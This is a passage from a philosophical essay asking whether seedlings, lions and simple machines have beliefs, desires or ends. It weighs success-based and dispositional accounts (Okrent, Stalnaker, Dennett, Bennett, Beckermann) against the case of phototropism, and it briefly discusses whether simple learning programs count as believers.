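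Okrent can make a better argument, because he treats success as part of being alive. He says that organisms are unlikely patterns of events, and that we call something alive only if it behaves in ways that keep such a pattern going in its actual environment. He adds that only living things can perceive. On this view, something that completely failed to keep its pattern going would not be alive, and so could not have ends or perceptions.

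This logically connects life to success, but to the wrong kind of success. Suppose that vets are feeding an injured lion through a tube. Her heart pumps and her cells repair themselves, but she keeps falling over when she tries to stand, and she can't reach the water she wants. She stays alive because her organs and the vets succeed. The success premise requires that the acts explained by her own desires and perceptions succeed, and the definition of life does not guarantee that.

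The fact that failure kills therefore supports an evidential version of the success requirement better than a constitutive one. If an adult wild lion has looked after herself for years, many of her acts must have worked, so an observer can reasonably expect her to want what lions need and to perceive buffalo roughly where they are.

### What an observer adds

Some of Okrent's remarks are about what observers can tell. He says that if a creature's responses did not help it reach an end, we would be "hard put to determine" that any of them was a perception. This may be true, but he needs a conclusion about whether any of them would be a perception.

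One could require discernible success, meaning success that an observer could recognise. Whether this adds anything to the success requirement depends on who the observer is. When the lions of Addo met prey at night, Hayward and colleagues turned off their spotlights and judged the outcome by sound or by the light of the moon and stars. If a hunt ended in thick bush and the lions then stayed still for more than two hours, the researchers walked in to identify the carcass. If the researchers had stayed in the car and missed some of the kills, the lions would have had fewer successes that the researchers could discern, but they would have wanted to eat just as much.

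If the observer instead notices everything, every success is discernible, and the word "discernible" adds nothing to the requirement. The word makes most sense on the evidential reading, because an observer can use a lion's success as evidence of what she wants only if the observer can detect that success.

A similar difficulty arises for Okrent's account of content. A reviewer of *Rational Animals* noted that Okrent sometimes talks about having beliefs and desires and sometimes about the role these concepts play in explanations. Okrent writes in the book that a state gets its content from its role in explaining and justifying what the agent does. The reviewer worried that a lion would then have beliefs only because people are inclined to explain her behaviour that way, and that nothing in the lion might correspond to those beliefs.

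Okrent's best reply comes from his argument against a different opponent, Brandom, who says that actions are performances for which it is appropriate to offer reasons. Okrent points out that it can be appropriate to offer a reason even if nobody ever does. When his dog drops a toy at his feet and nuzzles him, it is appropriate to explain that the dog wants to play fetch and believes that doing this will get him to throw the toy. That explanation would still be appropriate if nobody were around who could give it.

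Okrent compares this with being pleasant. One can't understand what "pleasant" means without understanding pleasure in beings like us. Following Brandom, he calls this sense dependence. Pleasant things would be reference dependent on us if they couldn't be pleasant unless we existed. Okrent denies this, because even if we didn't exist, it would still be true that they would please us if we did exist and came across them. Similarly, the concept of a belief may be sense dependent on the concept of explanation without the dog's beliefs depending on anyone who explains them.

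This answers the worry that the lion's beliefs would vanish if people did. It does not fully answer the reviewer, who had already allowed that an animal's adaptability might make it more appropriate to attribute beliefs to it. An explanation can be appropriate for some purpose without being true. Sailors find their position by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the Earth, though there is no such sphere. Okrent needs a sense of "appropriate" in which attributing a belief to the dog is appropriate only if the dog really has it. If he explains this sense using facts about the dog's behaviour, he will have to show from those facts why the attribution is true as well as useful.

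### What *Nature and Normativity* adds

Okrent tries to say more about these facts in a later book, *Nature and Normativity* (2018). Garson explains in a review that the book derives every "should" from an organism's need to keep itself going. Some ways of acting keep an organism alive and others kill it, so there is a right and a wrong way for it to act even if nothing represents the difference. The solar system also keeps its pattern going, so Okrent adds that an organism must be able to adapt. If its environment had been different, within limits, it would have behaved differently, in ways that tended to keep it alive.

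This condition is about what an organism would do, so it does not depend on how one counts acts. It also deals better with bad luck. A seedling tied to a stake fails to bend toward the lamp, but it would have bent if it had been free. According to Garson, Okrent attributes genuine beliefs and desires only to organisms that can work out the likely effects of different actions. Bacteria adjust to their surroundings but cannot learn from mistakes, and only some of the organisms that can learn can also work out these effects.

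Garson's main objection is that too many things meet the condition. The parts of a candle flame interact in ways that keep it burning, and if someone blows on it gently, it changes shape and goes on burning. Hurricanes also maintain themselves. Yet there is no right or wrong way for a flame to behave. Garson adds that such accounts tend to give organisms too many goals. If a mouse defecates every time it eats cheese, behaviour directed at eating cheese will also count as directed at defecating.

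Some philosophers avoid the problem of the flame by making goals depend on the observer. Ernest Nagel, for example, came to think that whether a system is goal-directed depends on how people analyse it. Garson points out that Okrent can't take this option. Okrent uses goals to explain how there can be creatures that give explanations, so he can't also use those creatures to explain what has a goal.

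The success requirement makes success necessary for having ends, not sufficient, so the flame does not refute it. But the requirement was supposed to follow from an account of acting for an end. If that account cannot explain why a seedling bending toward a lamp has an end and a flame bending in a draught does not, it gives us little reason to deny that a creature has ends just because it usually fails.

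## Reading a tropism as a minimal case of belief and desire

Okrent's account of ends struggles to separate a seedling from a candle flame. Some other philosophers define belief and desire without mentioning life or natural ends. Their definitions depend on what a system is disposed to do and whether doing it would get the system what it wants in suitable circumstances. These philosophers had people and animals in mind, but their definitions, taken literally, also seem to cover the seedling beside the lamp. Few of them say that a tropism is a very simple case of instrumental rationality, and Okrent rejects the idea, so this reading comes mostly from what the definitions imply.

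### Definitions that require conditional success

In *Inquiry*, Robert Stalnaker defines desire and belief in terms of each other. Wanting something means being disposed to do what would produce it if one's beliefs were true. Someone believes something if they are disposed to do what would tend to get them what they want if it and their other beliefs were true. Stanley quotes both definitions in *“Assertion” and Intentionality*, along with Stalnaker's remark that belief and desire are "correlative dispositional states".

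Suppose Nora walks to the kitchen cupboard. If she wants tea and believes the cupboard contains some, her walk fits both definitions, because it would get her tea if her belief were true. But her walk also fits a stranger pair, in which she wants to get away from tea and believes the cupboard is the only place in the house without any. Her behaviour alone does not settle which belief and desire she has.

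Stalnaker therefore relies on the causes of a belief as well as its effects. He says beliefs involve what he calls indication. A state indicates that something is so if, in optimal conditions, a system is in that state only when, and because, it is so. For example, the rings of a tree indicate its age. Nora is in her present state because she saw someone put tea in the cupboard, and in optimal conditions people get into such states because there is tea there. So her state indicates that there is tea in the cupboard, which rules out the stranger pair.

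Frank Ramsey had made a similar suggestion in 1927 about a chicken that refuses to eat a certain kind of caterpillar. Its refusals are useful if and only if the caterpillars are poisonous. Ramsey proposed that a set of actions whose usefulness depends on some fact in this way "might be called a belief" in that fact. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, describes how J. T. Whyte turned the suggestion into a general theory in 1990. According to Whyte's success semantics, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the actions it causes will fulfil the desires that motivate them.

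None of these definitions requires frequent success. If Ramsey's chicken moved to a farm where the caterpillars looked the same but were harmless, it might refuse 500 of them over its life and miss a meal each time. Its refusals would still have been useful if the caterpillars had been poisonous, so on Ramsey's proposal it would believe that they were poisonous, and be wrong every time. A system can satisfy a definition like this without ever getting what it wants, so these definitions do not support the success requirement. They matter here because they seem to make conditional success enough for belief and desire.

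### What the seedling would believe and want

As noted in the first section, Stalnaker's definition of desire is difficult to apply to plants because if a plant has no beliefs, there is nothing to suppose true. But since he defines belief and desire together, we can propose one of each and check whether the pair fits. Suppose the seedling wants its leaves exposed to light and believes there is more light to the left.

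| What the definitions require | What the seedling has |
|---|---|
| Desire: a disposition to act in ways that would bring about exposure to light if its beliefs were true | It bends left when its left side is lit and right when its right side is lit |
| Belief: a state that disposes it to act in ways that would satisfy this desire if there were more light to the left | More active phototropins on the left, which lead it to bend left |
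| Indication: in good conditions, it is in this state only when, and because, there is more light to the left | In ordinary daylight, the phototropins on the left are more active because more light comes from there |

The indication condition also rules out the seedling's version of the stranger pair, in which the seedling wants darkness and believes that the left is dark. The phototropins on the left become more active when that side is lit, so their activity cannot indicate darkness there.

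The reading also allows the seedling to be mistaken. Suppose an experimenter puts it in a dark room, wraps its stem in black tape and feeds a thin optical fibre through the tape on the left. The fibre lights the left side of the stem, so the seedling bends left, but its leaves stay in the dark. On this reading, it falsely believes that there is more light to the left. Instrumental rationality requires only that it do what would satisfy its desire if its belief were true. The seedling does this, as did the woman who reached for the tonic because she mistook petrol for gin.

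A seedling tied to a stake, by contrast, has a true belief that there is more light to its left, but it cannot act on that belief. On this reading, we can therefore distinguish a seedling that fails because it is mistaken from one that fails because something stops it. We make the same distinction when we explain why a person failed, but we don't need it to explain the iron bar's behavior.

One could reply that Stalnaker's definitions are about acting, and that a seedling does not act. But Stalnaker can't define acting as doing something because of one's beliefs and desires, since, as Stanley explains, he wants to say what these states are without relying on notions that presuppose them. He needs some other account of action that includes walking to a cupboard and excludes bending toward a lamp. He also describes the owner of beliefs and desires as "a potentially rational agent", which seems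 to exclude plants, but he would have to explain this phrase without presupposing belief and desire too.

It is hard to find a philosopher who accepts the whole reading. Maher partly agrees with it, suggesting on the Brains Blog that some plant responses plausibly count as perceptions because they help the plant maintain itself as its surroundings change. But in *representing plants* (2017), Maher doubts that botanists gain anything by saying that plants represent the world. Michael Tye, quoted in *Plants Sense. But Only Animals Perceive*, says that plants have no beliefs or desires, and describes their behaviour as inflexible and incapable of changing through learning. Stalnaker's definitions do not mention flexibility or learning, so anyone who agrees with Tye has to add something to them.

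### Light, its direction or sugar

Saying that a seedling wants light is easier than explaining why the content of its states should be light and not something else. A belief that explains why the seedling bends left has to be about the direction of the light, not merely its presence. If Nora knows only that there is a lamp somewhere in a dark room, she has no reason to walk left instead of right.

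The seedling's desire could be for light or for the sugar that its leaves make in light. These usually come together, but an experimenter could separate them by removing carbon dioxide from the air, since leaves need it to make sugar. The seedling would still bend toward the lamp, and the same bending would be a success if it wants light but a failure if it wants sugar.

With people, we can usually tell what a belief is about by looking at how it combines with different desires. Suppose a man opens the cupboard when he is hungry, stays out of the kitchen when he is on a diet, and points a guest to the cupboard when she asks for something sweet. The success of all these actions depends on there being cookies in the cupboard, so that is probably what he believes. Nanay compares this method to solving simultaneous equations, since each action helps determine what the beliefs behind it are about.

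More than one pair of belief and desire can explain why a seedling bends to the left. We can say that it wants light and believes there is more light to the left, or that it wants sugar and believes leaning left will produce sugar. Both pairs predict the same bend in every situation. Seeing how the belief combined with a second desire could help us tell which pair is right, but the seedling has no second desire.

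Roots would provide a second constraint on what a plant believes and desires if one belief guided both its roots and its shoot. In some plants, including thale cress, roots bend away from blue light. If we treat the whole plant as one believer, a state caused by light on the left leads the shoot to grow left and the root to grow right. Light on the left makes both responses appropriate, whereas sugar on the left would give the root no reason to turn away. This favours reading the belief as about light rather than sugar. But the states that guide the shoot are in the shoot and those that guide the root are in the root, so it is doubtful that one belief guides both.

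Stalnaker's theory of content helps answer the related objection that a seedling can't believe anything about light because it has no concept of light. He holds that the content of a belief depends on which possibilities it distinguishes, however the believer represents them. A seedling could therefore have a belief about light without thinking of it as light. But this doesn't settle whether the belief is about light or sugar, because in some possible situations, such as the room without carbon dioxide, light is available and sugar is not.

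The seedling's state might instead mean only that the left side of its stem is receiving more blue light. The seedling with the optical fibre would then be right. Seedlings with working phototropins would hardly ever be wrong, and we would lose the distinction between being mistaken and being prevented.

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, discusses the same problem for a frog that swallows a lead pellet. The signal from the frog's eye is wrong if it means that there is a fly, but right if it means only that a dark patch is moving across the retina. One can always interpret the signal as having less demanding content (a fly, or a pellet, or anything else that produces the signal), until the eye counts as making no mistakes.

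Dennett thinks we should choose an interpretation by asking what the mechanism is for. He describes an American vending machine that goes into a certain state when someone inserts a quarter. Someone then ships the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same weight, size and metal as an American quarter. If the Panamanian owner chose the machine because it could detect quarter-balboas, the same state now means that someone has inserted a quarter-balboa, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. An American quarter now triggers that state in error. Dennett says that for organisms, natural selection takes the place of the owner.

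This approach rules out the condition of the stem, since an uneven distribution of blue light across a stem does a plant no good by itself. But it does not help us choose between light and sugar. Plants that bent toward the light presumably left more offspring because their leaves caught more light and therefore made more sugar, so either could reasonably be what the bending is for. Dennett holds that when more than one interpretation of a function has good support, there is no fact about which is correct.

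Dennett applies the same view to people, and many philosophers disagree. Suppose that a man travels to a planet with animals that look exactly like horses but belong to another species. Jerry Fodor, John Searle and others hold that when he sees one, there is a fact about whether he thinks he is seeing a horse, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett denies this. Both sides can agree that there is no fact about whether the seedling wants light or sugar. Dennett can say that the seedling's states are still like ours, only with much less to determine their content, while his opponents can say that the states are not beliefs and desires because there is no such fact.

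### True beliefs that do not lead to success

Whyte says that the truth of a belief guarantees the success of the actions it causes. Robert Brandom disputed this in 1994. In Nanay's example, someone correctly believes that there are cookies in the cupboard and that the cupboard is in the kitchen, but does not know that the cupboard is locked. Their attempt to get the cookies fails even though all the beliefs behind it are true.

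The same problem arises for the seedling tied to a stake. If the truth condition of its belief is whatever guarantees that its leaves get more light, then the belief must include not only that there is more light to the left, but also that nobody has tied up the stem, that the stem can still grow, that no cat is about to eat it, and so on. This makes the belief very complex, though the theory was supposed to give the seedling a very simple one.

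Another objection, from Simon Blackburn, is that a true belief can lead to failure if the agent also has false beliefs. Someone who knows that the cookies are in the cupboard won't find them if he thinks the cupboard is in the garage. The usual reply is to look at how each belief contributes to many different actions. Blackburn's objection doesn't apply to the seedling, because it has no other beliefs to misdirect it, but this simplicity also makes the content of its desire harder to determine.

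Whyte answered the problem of the locked cupboard by saying that people who act also believe that nothing will physically prevent them from succeeding. On this view, the person who goes to the locked cupboard has a false belief. Nanay argues that this answer fails however one understands the extra belief. If people are supposed to need the belief before they will act, the claim seems wrong. They only have to lack the belief that something will prevent them, and they often try things that they expect might fail. If the extra belief is defined as whatever must be added to guarantee success when all the beliefs are true, then true beliefs lead to success by definition, and the theory doesn't explain what our other beliefs mean. The extra belief is even less plausible for a seedling, which would need a state that represented the absence of stakes. Nothing in the mechanism of phototropism looks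 like such a state.

Nanay's own solution is to limit the theory to the states that immediately guide actions, which he calls pragmatic representations. To pick up an apple, for example, a person must represent where it is, how big it is and roughly how heavy it is. If she gets these right, she may still fail, since the apple could explode when she touches it. But she is more likely to succeed than if she had got them wrong:

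P(success | correct) > P(success | incorrect)

Nanay requires this to hold whatever else is going on in the person's mind. The content of the representation is the condition that raises the probability of success in this way. He adds that the action must not be part of a larger one that the representation also makes more likely to succeed, so that the content isn't about only a fragment of the action. For example, the representation that guides grasping an apple is about what matters for grasping it, not only for reaching toward it.

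Suppose that 100 seedlings bend left toward a lamp and 90 of them get more light. Another 100 bend left because of optical fibres, with no lamp on that side, and only 5 get more light, because someone leaves a door open. The probability of success is 0.90 with a lamp on the left and 0.05 without one, so the state that guides the bend plausibly has the content "there is more light to the left". The 10 seedlings that failed despite the lamp don't rule this out, because the lamp only has to make success more likely.

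But other conditions also raise the probability of success. A seedling is more likely to reach the light if nobody has tied it to a stake, whatever its inner states. By Nanay's formula, the seedling would then also represent the absence of a stake, and the person would represent the absence of explosives as part of what they represent about the apple. Nanay needs a further reason to exclude these conditions. *Still Unsuccessful* (González de Prado Salas 2018) also concludes that his revision has "seemingly decisive flaws".

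Even if the revision works, it does not give the seedling a belief, because Nanay denies that pragmatic representations are beliefs. He describes people who throw a basketball while wearing goggles that shift everything they see to the left. They miss at first and then learn to compensate. When they take the goggles off, they miss again until they readjust. Nanay argues that while they readjust, the state that guides their throws changes but their beliefs about where the basket is do not.

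Nanay also says that a movement is an action because a pragmatic representation triggers or accompanies it. So we would have to know whether the seedling has a pragmatic representation before we could know whether its bend is an action. Nanay extends the theory to animals that run from predators or chase prey, because he assumes that they act. We could use his formula to work out what the seedling represents, if it represents anything, but not whether it does.

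### The intentional stance and the lectern

Dennett's approach avoids the question of which inner state is the belief. In *True Believers*, he distinguishes the intentional stance from two other ways of predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, we predict from a thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics. In the design stance, we assume that it will do what it is designed to do. For example, almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring from its setting, without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery.

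The intentional stance works for some very simple systems. One can predict that a thermostat will turn off the boiler when it believes the room has reached the desired temperature. Dennett advises planting apple trees that are "particularly cautious about concluding that it is spring" in places with late spring storms. He also mentions clams, and an electrician who talked about tricking lightning into taking a worse path to the ground.

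Dennett admits that this is a "motley assortment" of serious attributions, useful metaphors and worse. But he thinks that trying to sort the real believers from the rest would take forever unless we simply decided where to stop. He is interested in the fact that the strategy works at all in these cases.

Dennett imagines that the lectern in the room where he is speaking believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with this belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern does. If behaving as such an agent would is enough for having beliefs and desires, then everything has them.

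Dennett answers that the intentional stance doesn't help us predict what the lectern will do. We already knew that it would stay where it was, and we picked a belief and a desire to match. With people and animals, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict what they will do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) state this condition more strictly in *AI Wellbeing*. They take Dennett to hold that a system has beliefs only if attributing them explains it better than treating it as a physical system or an artefact would.

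Attributing beliefs and desires to a seedling helps us predict its behavior more than it does for a lectern. A child who has never heard of phototropins can predict that the seedling will bend toward a lamp, and will change direction if someone moves the lamp. But we can make the same predictions from the design stance, knowing only that shoots turn toward blue light.

When the two stances disagree, the design stance seems to do better. The seedling described earlier has a small blue lamp on its left and a strong red one on its right. If it wants light for its leaves and believes the relevant truths about its surroundings, it should bend right. Someone who knows how the stem works expects it to bend left. We can correct the intentional prediction by adding that the seedling doesn't notice red light, but that correction comes from botany, so we are choosing the belief to fit the behaviour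 instead of using it to predict the behaviour. The belief attributed to the lectern had the same fault. Even with this correction, the intentional stance predicts only that the tip will lean left, whereas the posture equation predicts the angle.

If the intentional stance must predict better than the alternatives, the seedling seems to fail the condition, and so does the thermostat, at least for an engineer. But this condition makes belief depend on how much the observer knows, which Dennett calls intolerable. He discusses an objection from Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians intelligent enough to predict everything people do from physics alone. People would be to the Martians what thermostats are to engineers, so from the Martians' point of view people would apparently have no beliefs.

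Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real pattern. If a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, the Martians can predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But he could have placed the order in countless other ways, with the same effect on the market. Unless the Martians see that these different movements would all be ways of ordering the shares, they miss a pattern that exists whether or not anyone needs it to make predictions.

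Given this reply, we should now ask whether the seedling's behaviour has a pattern that only the intentional stance reveals. It does have a pattern that a purely physical description would miss. Wheat and thale cress shoots both turn toward a lamp although they are built differently, and mutants that lack two of the usual auxin carriers still do so in continuous light. But the design stance also reveals this pattern, without mentioning beliefs, because it covers any shoot that works as shoots normally do.

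Dennett may not mind this result. He compares a simple thermostat with increasingly elaborate ones. The simple one hardly qualifies as having a belief about heat, because the same device could control the level of water in a tank or the speed of a train. If engineers give it the ability to see people shivering, enough geography to know that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel, its inner states become harder to interpret as being about anything but the temperature of a room. Dennett says there is "no magic moment" in this series when real representation begins.

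On this view, the seedling belongs near the simple thermostat. The auxin difference that curves its stem is a little like the thermostat's switch, since either light or gravity can produce it. Jonathan Bennett wants a clearer boundary. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he asks why we should not always prefer chemical explanations, which are more general and can be more precise.

### When a prediction needs something like a false belief

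McGregor and Chrisley (2020), in *The Physical Mandate for Belief‑Goal Psychology*, try to show when an observer would need to posit beliefs even if she had no concept of minds. They imagine a scientist who understands only physical objects. She watches a ball roll down a rugged slope and, within five seconds, fall through one of two chutes 10 centimetres apart. A small blob sits on the floor. In more than 90 percent of trials, the blob is under the chute the ball falls through by the end of the five seconds.

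The scientist can work out where the blob will be after three seconds from where it starts, where it usually ends up and how fast it can move. She is treating the end of the movement much like a goal. But she doesn't need to attribute anything like a belief to the blob, since the ball might attract it as a magnet attracts iron.

Then, while the ball is still rolling, she closes a lead-lined box around the slope and uses a magnetic field to send the ball to the other chute. If nothing inside the closed box can affect the blob, it will keep heading for the first chute. To predict this, the scientist has to work out what movement would have brought the blob to the ball without the magnet. This imagined situation serves as a false belief. McGregor and Chrisley conclude that we should expect an agent to behave in ways that would achieve its goals if its beliefs were true, which is again conditional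 success.

We can put the seedling in a similar situation. Suppose a timer will turn off the left lamp after an hour and turn on another lamp on the right for the rest of the day. Until then, the timer can't affect the seedling. The seedling will begin to bend left, as it would if the left lamp were going to stay on. Like the blob's behaviour, the seedling's makes sense in a situation that is not the actual one.

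However, McGregor and Chrisley also require that reasoning from the outcome be the most practical way to predict the behaviour. The blob meets this condition because the slope is so irregular that the scientist can see no pattern in which starting conditions lead to which chute. They add that if the ball went left whenever she released it to the left, she could predict the blob's behaviour without mentioning where the ball ended up. The seedling is like this simpler case because it bends left when a lamp shines on its left side, so we can predict the bend from the lamp's present position. Their argument therefore gives us no reason to attribute beliefs to the seedling, but it doesn't show that the seedling has none, since they offer their conditions as sufficient, not necessary.

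### Simple programs that learn

Stalnaker's definitions do not include this requirement, and they apply to machines as well as plants. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that some simple computer programs would also have beliefs under these definitions. They also cite a similar definition by Ruth Barcan Marcus, on which someone believes something if, given their desires, needs and circumstances, they are disposed to act as though it were true.

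Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give the example of a simple reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error to obtain more of a numerical reward. Suppose it finds its way around a maze and turns left whenever a sensor registers a coin on the left. It responds differently to different surroundings in ways that help it reach its goal. They say this could be enough for belief on either definition. If it is, the seedling's response to light seems to be enough too.

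Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do not treat this as an objection to the definitions. They are mainly interested in more elaborate programs, which use a language model to plan and keep written records of their observations. One of these, in a simulated town, had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans. Without the goal, they say, little would connect all these conversations. The seedling's bend is a single response to a single kind of stimulus, so there is nothing for a desire to connect. That is a reason to find the attribution more useful for the program than for the seedling, but Stalnaker's definitions do not require it to be useful.

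Anyone who thinks that neither the seedling nor the maze program has beliefs must therefore add a requirement to the definitions. Requiring the system to learn would exclude the seedling, on present evidence, but not the program, and requiring it to be alive would exclude only the program.

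## The objection that one simple mechanism explains the behaviour

Stalnaker's definitions let us explain a seedling's bend by a belief and a desire, but a botanist can explain it by uneven growth alone. If that explanation covers everything the seedling does, the belief and desire seem to add nothing. Stated this loosely, the objection also applies to people, since every movement a person makes presumably has a physical explanation. Bennett tries to state it so that it counts against seedlings but not people.

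### The unity condition

Bennett's first example is a thermostat. We can say that it does what it can to keep the room close to 68 degrees. We can also say that its switch closes when its temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens when it rises to 70. The second statement covers all the same behaviour, and we can explain why it is true without treating 68 degrees as a goal. Bennett concludes that the first statement, however interesting to philosophers, is false.

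A dog is different. It may run, dig, swim or keep still to get food, and it may do so because of something it sees, smells or hears. Each movement has its own physical explanation, but what they all have in common is that the dog did what it thought would get it food. Knowing this lets us make predictions such as "It will go after that rabbit somehow". According to Bennett's unity condition, a system has genuine beliefs and desires only if some class of its inputs and outputs meets two requirements:

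- A single belief-desire account covers the class. There is one kind of goal, G, and on each occasion the system behaved as it did because it thought this was the way to get G.
- No one mechanistic generalization covers the class.

A mechanistic generalization links one sensory kind of input to one motor kind of output. A sensory kind groups stimuli by what they are like in themselves, and a motor kind groups outputs by how the body moves. Bennett contrasts these with evidential kinds, which group stimuli by what they are evidence for, and instrumental kinds, which group movements by what they are likely to bring about. For example, smelling of leopard is a sensory kind, while being a sign that a leopard is near is an evidential kind, which could include a smell, a growl and a paw print.

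In *How to read minds in behavior*, Bennett (1991) imagines an animal that gives a certain call whenever it sees a black patch in the middle of a clear sky. It might be warning its group of a predator, or the patch might simply trigger the call. Suppose we then find dozens of other stimuli that lead to the same call. If all these occasions share a faint smell, we can again explain the call by a simple trigger. But if they share nothing except that each gives the animal evidence of a predator, we have reason to say that it thinks a predator is nearby.

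A chameleon catching a fly might seem to want the fly and to think that flicking out its tongue will get it. Bennett asks us to suppose that a fairly simple causal link runs from the fly's position to the tongue's movement. He expects thoughtful people to respond "Oh, so that's all it was!" and decide that the belief-desire account was wrong.

I find this the weakest part of Bennett's case. If one mechanism explains everything the chameleon does, then we don't need to mention its beliefs, but it might still have them. Bennett says that the concepts of belief and desire are nothing if they are not explanatory, which would rule that out, but he argues for this elsewhere and takes it for granted here. Otherwise he relies on our reaction to the chameleon, and later in the paper he says that intuitions about such marginal creatures are not worth much.

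### Light, gravity and touch

The seedling's response to light fails the condition. The input is always more blue light reaching one side of the stem than the other, and the output is always faster growth on the darker side. The seedling can respond to a lamp in any direction, but Bennett counts input-output rules that differ only in the settings of a few parameters as one rule. If the lamp were at 60 degrees from the vertical instead of 90, the tip would settle at 30 degrees instead of 45 by the same rule.

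Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, describes a way to check such a verdict. Suppose an animal makes the same movement whenever it meets a particular smell. The smell usually means leopards are near, and the movement usually gets the animal away from them. To find out whether it is really avoiding leopards, we should give it other evidence of leopards and put it where it needs a different movement to escape. If it still avoids them, we learn something from the generalization about leopards that we don't learn from the one about smells.

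We can vary the seedling's situation in the same two ways. We can change its evidence by using the strong red lamp and the small blue one again, and it will probably bend toward the blue lamp, even though that is the poorer source. We can also tie its stem to a stake so that it needs a different movement to get light, but it will not make one. The leaf stalks may turn toward the lamp, but they would have done that without the stake. In both cases, the rule about blue light and growth predicts the seedling's behaviour better than the rule that it does whatever will get it light.

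But plants respond to more than light. If a young pea plant leans over, its stem responds to gravity by curving upward. If one of its tendrils touches a twig, the tendril coils around it and helps hold the plant up among its neighbours. Light, gravity and touch are different kinds of stimulus, but the responses to them all tend to bring the leaves into the light. No single mechanistic rule seems to explain all three responses.

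The posture equation covers both light and gravity by adding a separate term for each. Adding terms is not enough to make one generalization out of two. If it were, a long enough equation would cover everything a dog does for food, and no animal would satisfy the unity condition.

One could also reply that light and gravity both bend the stem through auxin. Bennett says that inputs belong to one sensory kind if they strike the animal in the same way, even if they look different to us, so perhaps the growing part of the stem receives only one kind of input. But sights and smells also affect a dog's legs through the same nerves, and we don't conclude the dog has only one sense. It seems fairer to count the stimuli where the plant detects them, which gives the pea three kinds of input.

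In his 1983 paper, Bennett says that a mechanistic explanation is preferable to a single goal-based generalization, even if it takes perhaps two or three mechanistic generalizations to cover the same behaviour. A botanist could list more than three, since many shoots also grow taller when they detect light reflected from the leaves of nearby plants. But the responses do not always serve the same goal. When the only lamp is level with a seedling, its response to gravity keeps it from turning all the way to the lamp, as separate rules for light and gravity predict. The goal of getting light does not predict this compromise, because a creature that wanted only light, and had evidence that all of it came from the lamp, would have no reason to stop at 45 degrees.

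Having many mechanisms is not sufficient either. Bennett imagines a man who hates about forty cities, each for a different reason. All of them happen to elect their councils by ward, and they are the only cities he knows that do. We cannot predict from this whether he will hate the next such city he visits. If an animal's food-getting mechanisms were together in one body by a similar coincidence, its wanting food would not explain or predict anything. Bennett therefore requires that the animal have the mechanisms because they get it food, which could happen through evolution or learning. Plants do well on this requirement. The pea presumably inherited its three responses because they helped its ancestors reach light, so on Bennett's account its main shortcoming is that it has too few mechanisms.

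### Objections from Davidson and Peacocke

Donald Davidson took the condition to imply that an animal could lose its beliefs through a scientific discovery. A chameleon would have beliefs until someone found the mechanism that controls its tongue. Bennett replies that the condition depends on whether a single mechanism exists, not on whether anyone knows about it. Someone who found one would discover that the chameleon's hunting had never shown belief. This gives Bennett's view an advantage over any view that makes beliefs depend on what an observer can predict.

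It also means we could be wrong about familiar animals, since nobody knows in detail what goes on in their nervous systems. Bennett thinks we can still be fairly confident, because when an animal uses many different muscles in response to many different sights, smells and sounds, a single mechanism is very unlikely to control all of it.

Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies could still want flies and act on beliefs about them. Bennett answers by asking what sets off the creature's one technique. If it is always the same kind of stimulus, he doesn't think many people will share Peacocke's intuition. If it is a wide variety of clues, the varied inputs are enough to satisfy the condition. This second answer seems right. A patient who can move only one eyelid may blink to answer questions about her family, her pain and the weather, so no single kind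 of stimulus explains when she blinks.

Bennett's first answer is less convincing if the creature has a memory. Suppose a chameleon sees a fly go behind a leaf, waits ten minutes, and then strikes at the spot as the fly comes out. It uses one technique on one kind of prey, yet it seems to have remembered the fly. Bennett acknowledges that he leaves out cases in which an input has no immediate effect but changes how the animal responds later. He adds that the concepts of belief and desire may require this ability, in which case the unity condition is only one of several things a believer needs.

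### Beckermann's mechanical bug

In *Why tropistic systems are not genuine intentional systems* (1988), Ansgar Beckermann is more concerned with what kind of mechanism a system has than with how many it has. He describes a mechanical bug with a ring of 24 light sensors on its back. The bug turns left or right until the front sensor receives the most light, and then it stops.

Beckermann gives three conditions that a self-moving system with a genuine want for G seems to satisfy:

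1. In a variety of situations, it behaves in ways that are apt to bring about G, and it does not always behave in the same way.
2. It stops behaving in these ways once it has achieved G.
3. An internal mechanism chooses the behaviour because it is apt to bring about G.

The bug satisfies the first two but not the third. If someone holds it in the air with a light to one side, its wheels will turn until the battery runs out. If it is on a disc that rotates left exactly as fast as the bug can turn right, and a light appears on its right, it will turn right but keep facing the same way. It could have faced the light by waiting for the disc to carry it round and only then starting to turn. Three rules about which way the wheels turn explain what the bug does in both ordinary and odd situations, while the claim that it does whatever will make it face the light is true only in ordinary ones.

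A system could satisfy the third condition with a simple search. Suppose it can make three movements and has an internal model of its surroundings. It uses the model to predict the result of the first movement, and makes that movement if the result includes G. Otherwise it tries out the second movement in the model, and then the third. If none would lead to G, it does nothing. A bug built like this would keep its wheels still while in the air.

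The seedling tied to a stake is much like the bug in the air. Its cells respond to the lamp as they would if the stem were free, and nothing in the seedling compares bending with other things it might do.

Beckermann also denies that the bug has beliefs. Its sensors are active only while light falls on them, so we can explain its behaviour by the light alone. By contrast, a second bug that worked out where a moving light had gone behind a screen, and kept following it, would have internal states that did not depend entirely on the light. He says that in tropistic systems all behaviour stops as soon as something blocks the stimulus, but a few seconds of blue light can make a seedling bend over the next hour or so in complete darkness. Still, if someone moved the lamp during that hour without turning it on, the seedling, unlike the second bug, would not keep track of the lamp's position.

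Beckermann's classification of animals is also questionable. He counts paramecia as tropistic, though Jennings found that they escape from irritating chemicals by trial and error. Yet Beckermann says that a machine that moves at random until it reaches a certain state is a better candidate for having a want than any tropistic system. By his own standard, a paramecium should be a better candidate than the bug or the seedling.

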